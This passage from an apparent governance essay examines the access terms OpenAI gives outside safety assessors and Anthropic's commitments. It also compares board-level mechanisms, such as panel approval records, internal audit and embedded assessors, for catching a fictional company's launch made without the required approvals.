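Transluce's terms are the most useful to directors because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive its complete findings about OpenAI's tests, without redactions or edits by managers. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, but Transluce can also take concerns directly to the SSC. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI may also redact confidential information from the public report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

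Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. OpenAI has rules for assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

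Apollo also negotiated some protection against censorship. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unflattering. Apollo can say publicly how the limits affected its conclusions. These terms are better than those of some earlier work. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

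The assessors' access to OpenAI is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo can freely discuss its work only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. The American radio network NPR reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

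Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

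Outside investigators need time as well as access. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Four months should allow more careful work, if OpenAI provides the material.

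By early December, Apollo was already complaining that OpenAI had limited its access during a safety pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article doesn't include OpenAI's reply to Meinke, so the two sides may have understood the agreed scope differently.

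These assessors probably wouldn't catch the error about Heron's features. They study models, tests and monitoring, and thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If a panel member whom OpenAI hasn't approved wanted to tell an Apollo researcher about the missing approvals, Apollo would have to bring OpenAI into the conversation first. Apollo could publish what the panel member said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

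Transluce may get closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a study of about eight weeks. The study would include information on how test results affect release decisions. An assessor might well ask for the panel's findings and could report a discrepancy to the SSC.

### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. In theory, Anthropic's pledge goes well beyond OpenAI's pilots, but a company can more easily be generous in a pledge than in a signed agreement. A fair comparison will have to look at the terms each company's assessors actually work under.

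Some evidence suggests that Anthropic accepts uncomfortable scrutiny. In November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to develop new models faster, and its findings worried people in the field, NPR reported. This doesn't prove that METR had the same access as an employee.

Two of Anthropic's older rules may matter more for directors. The first requires managers to get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. The second requires a yearly outside check on Anthropic's procedures. If those procedures required a panel to approve each feature, the check could reveal Heron's missing approvals, though probably months after the launch.

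Boards can also ask for outside reviews that already exist. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined several companies' most capable internal models and prepared a private report for each company. A director at one of these companies could ask to read its private report in full.

### Which checks would catch the error?

| Mechanism | Would it reveal the error about Heron? | When? | Does it depend on managers? |
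|---|---|---|---|
| Approval records from the panel | Yes | Thursday, during the meeting | Partly. They must send every feature to the panel |
| Private session with the panel | Yes, if someone raises the approvals | Friday, if the session comes before the launch | Partly. They may influence members' careers |
| Internal audit | Yes, if auditors compare the minutes with the panel's decisions | Probably weeks or months after the launch | Little, if the board guarantees access to records |
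| Directors' own staff | Yes | Thursday or Friday | Little with permanent access to the files, heavily without it |
| Employee channel | Perhaps, if someone notices that the launch plan is wrong | Friday at best, or up to three months later | Partly. They must not retaliate or control the channel |
| Safety case | Indirectly, by the missing arguments | Thursday, if the directors already have it | Heavily. Their staff write it |
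| Embedded assessors on OpenAI's terms | Probably not | After the launch, if at all | Heavily. The company controls access |

A board that could adopt only two of these should probably choose the approval records and internal audit. Directors would get the records in time to stop the launch, and auditors could check that the records were complete. Embedded assessors are better suited to the harder task of judging whether the tests behind an approval were any good.

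### Objections

Most directors can't judge a hacking test, and a long technical report may give them false confidence. They don't need technical training to notice that the chief executive named three features and the panel approved one. They do need expertise to judge whether the panel was right to approve file reading. They can get it by recruiting a technical director or hiring advisers, but they will still sometimes make the wrong judgment.

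A large developer may also release hundreds of features and updates a year, far too many for a part-time board to review. The panel could file every record where the directors' staff can search it, and alert directors only when a launch plan goes beyond an approval or a panel member dissents. The panel, rather than managers, must choose which cases to flag, since managers could leave out the awkward ones. Campos and colleagues also argue that companies can do much of the preparatory work, such as setting thresholds and predicting which protections a model will need, before the final training run. That would leave less to do in the weeks before a launch.

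Urgent fixes need different treatment. If attackers find a flaw in Heron on a Sunday night, staff should be free to switch off a feature or tighten a safeguard immediately. A fix that also gives the model a new ability is harder to handle. The company could allow it under an emergency rule, tell the directors within a day, and withdraw it if the panel hasn't approved it within a week. Auditors should count how often managers use the rule, because a team that declares an emergency every two weeks is probably avoiding review.

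The objection that managers can choose or pressure the panel is the hardest to answer, because accurate records of a bad approval don't help much. The board could require its own consent before anyone appoints or removes the chair, give members fixed terms, and let them send written dissents to directors. Boeing's experience suggests that these measures would reduce the pressure without ending it. The FAA lets some of Boeing's own engineers do safety certification work on its behalf. In 2024 a panel of experts found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against those engineers, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

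Suppose Heron's chief executive announces two approvals to the directors on Thursday, learns on Friday that both are missing, and pressures the chair into signing them by Monday. The directors' records now match what they were told. A panel member might still object in writing or in a private session. If no one does, a careful director could check the dates and ask why the chief executive announced the approvals four days before the chair signed them.
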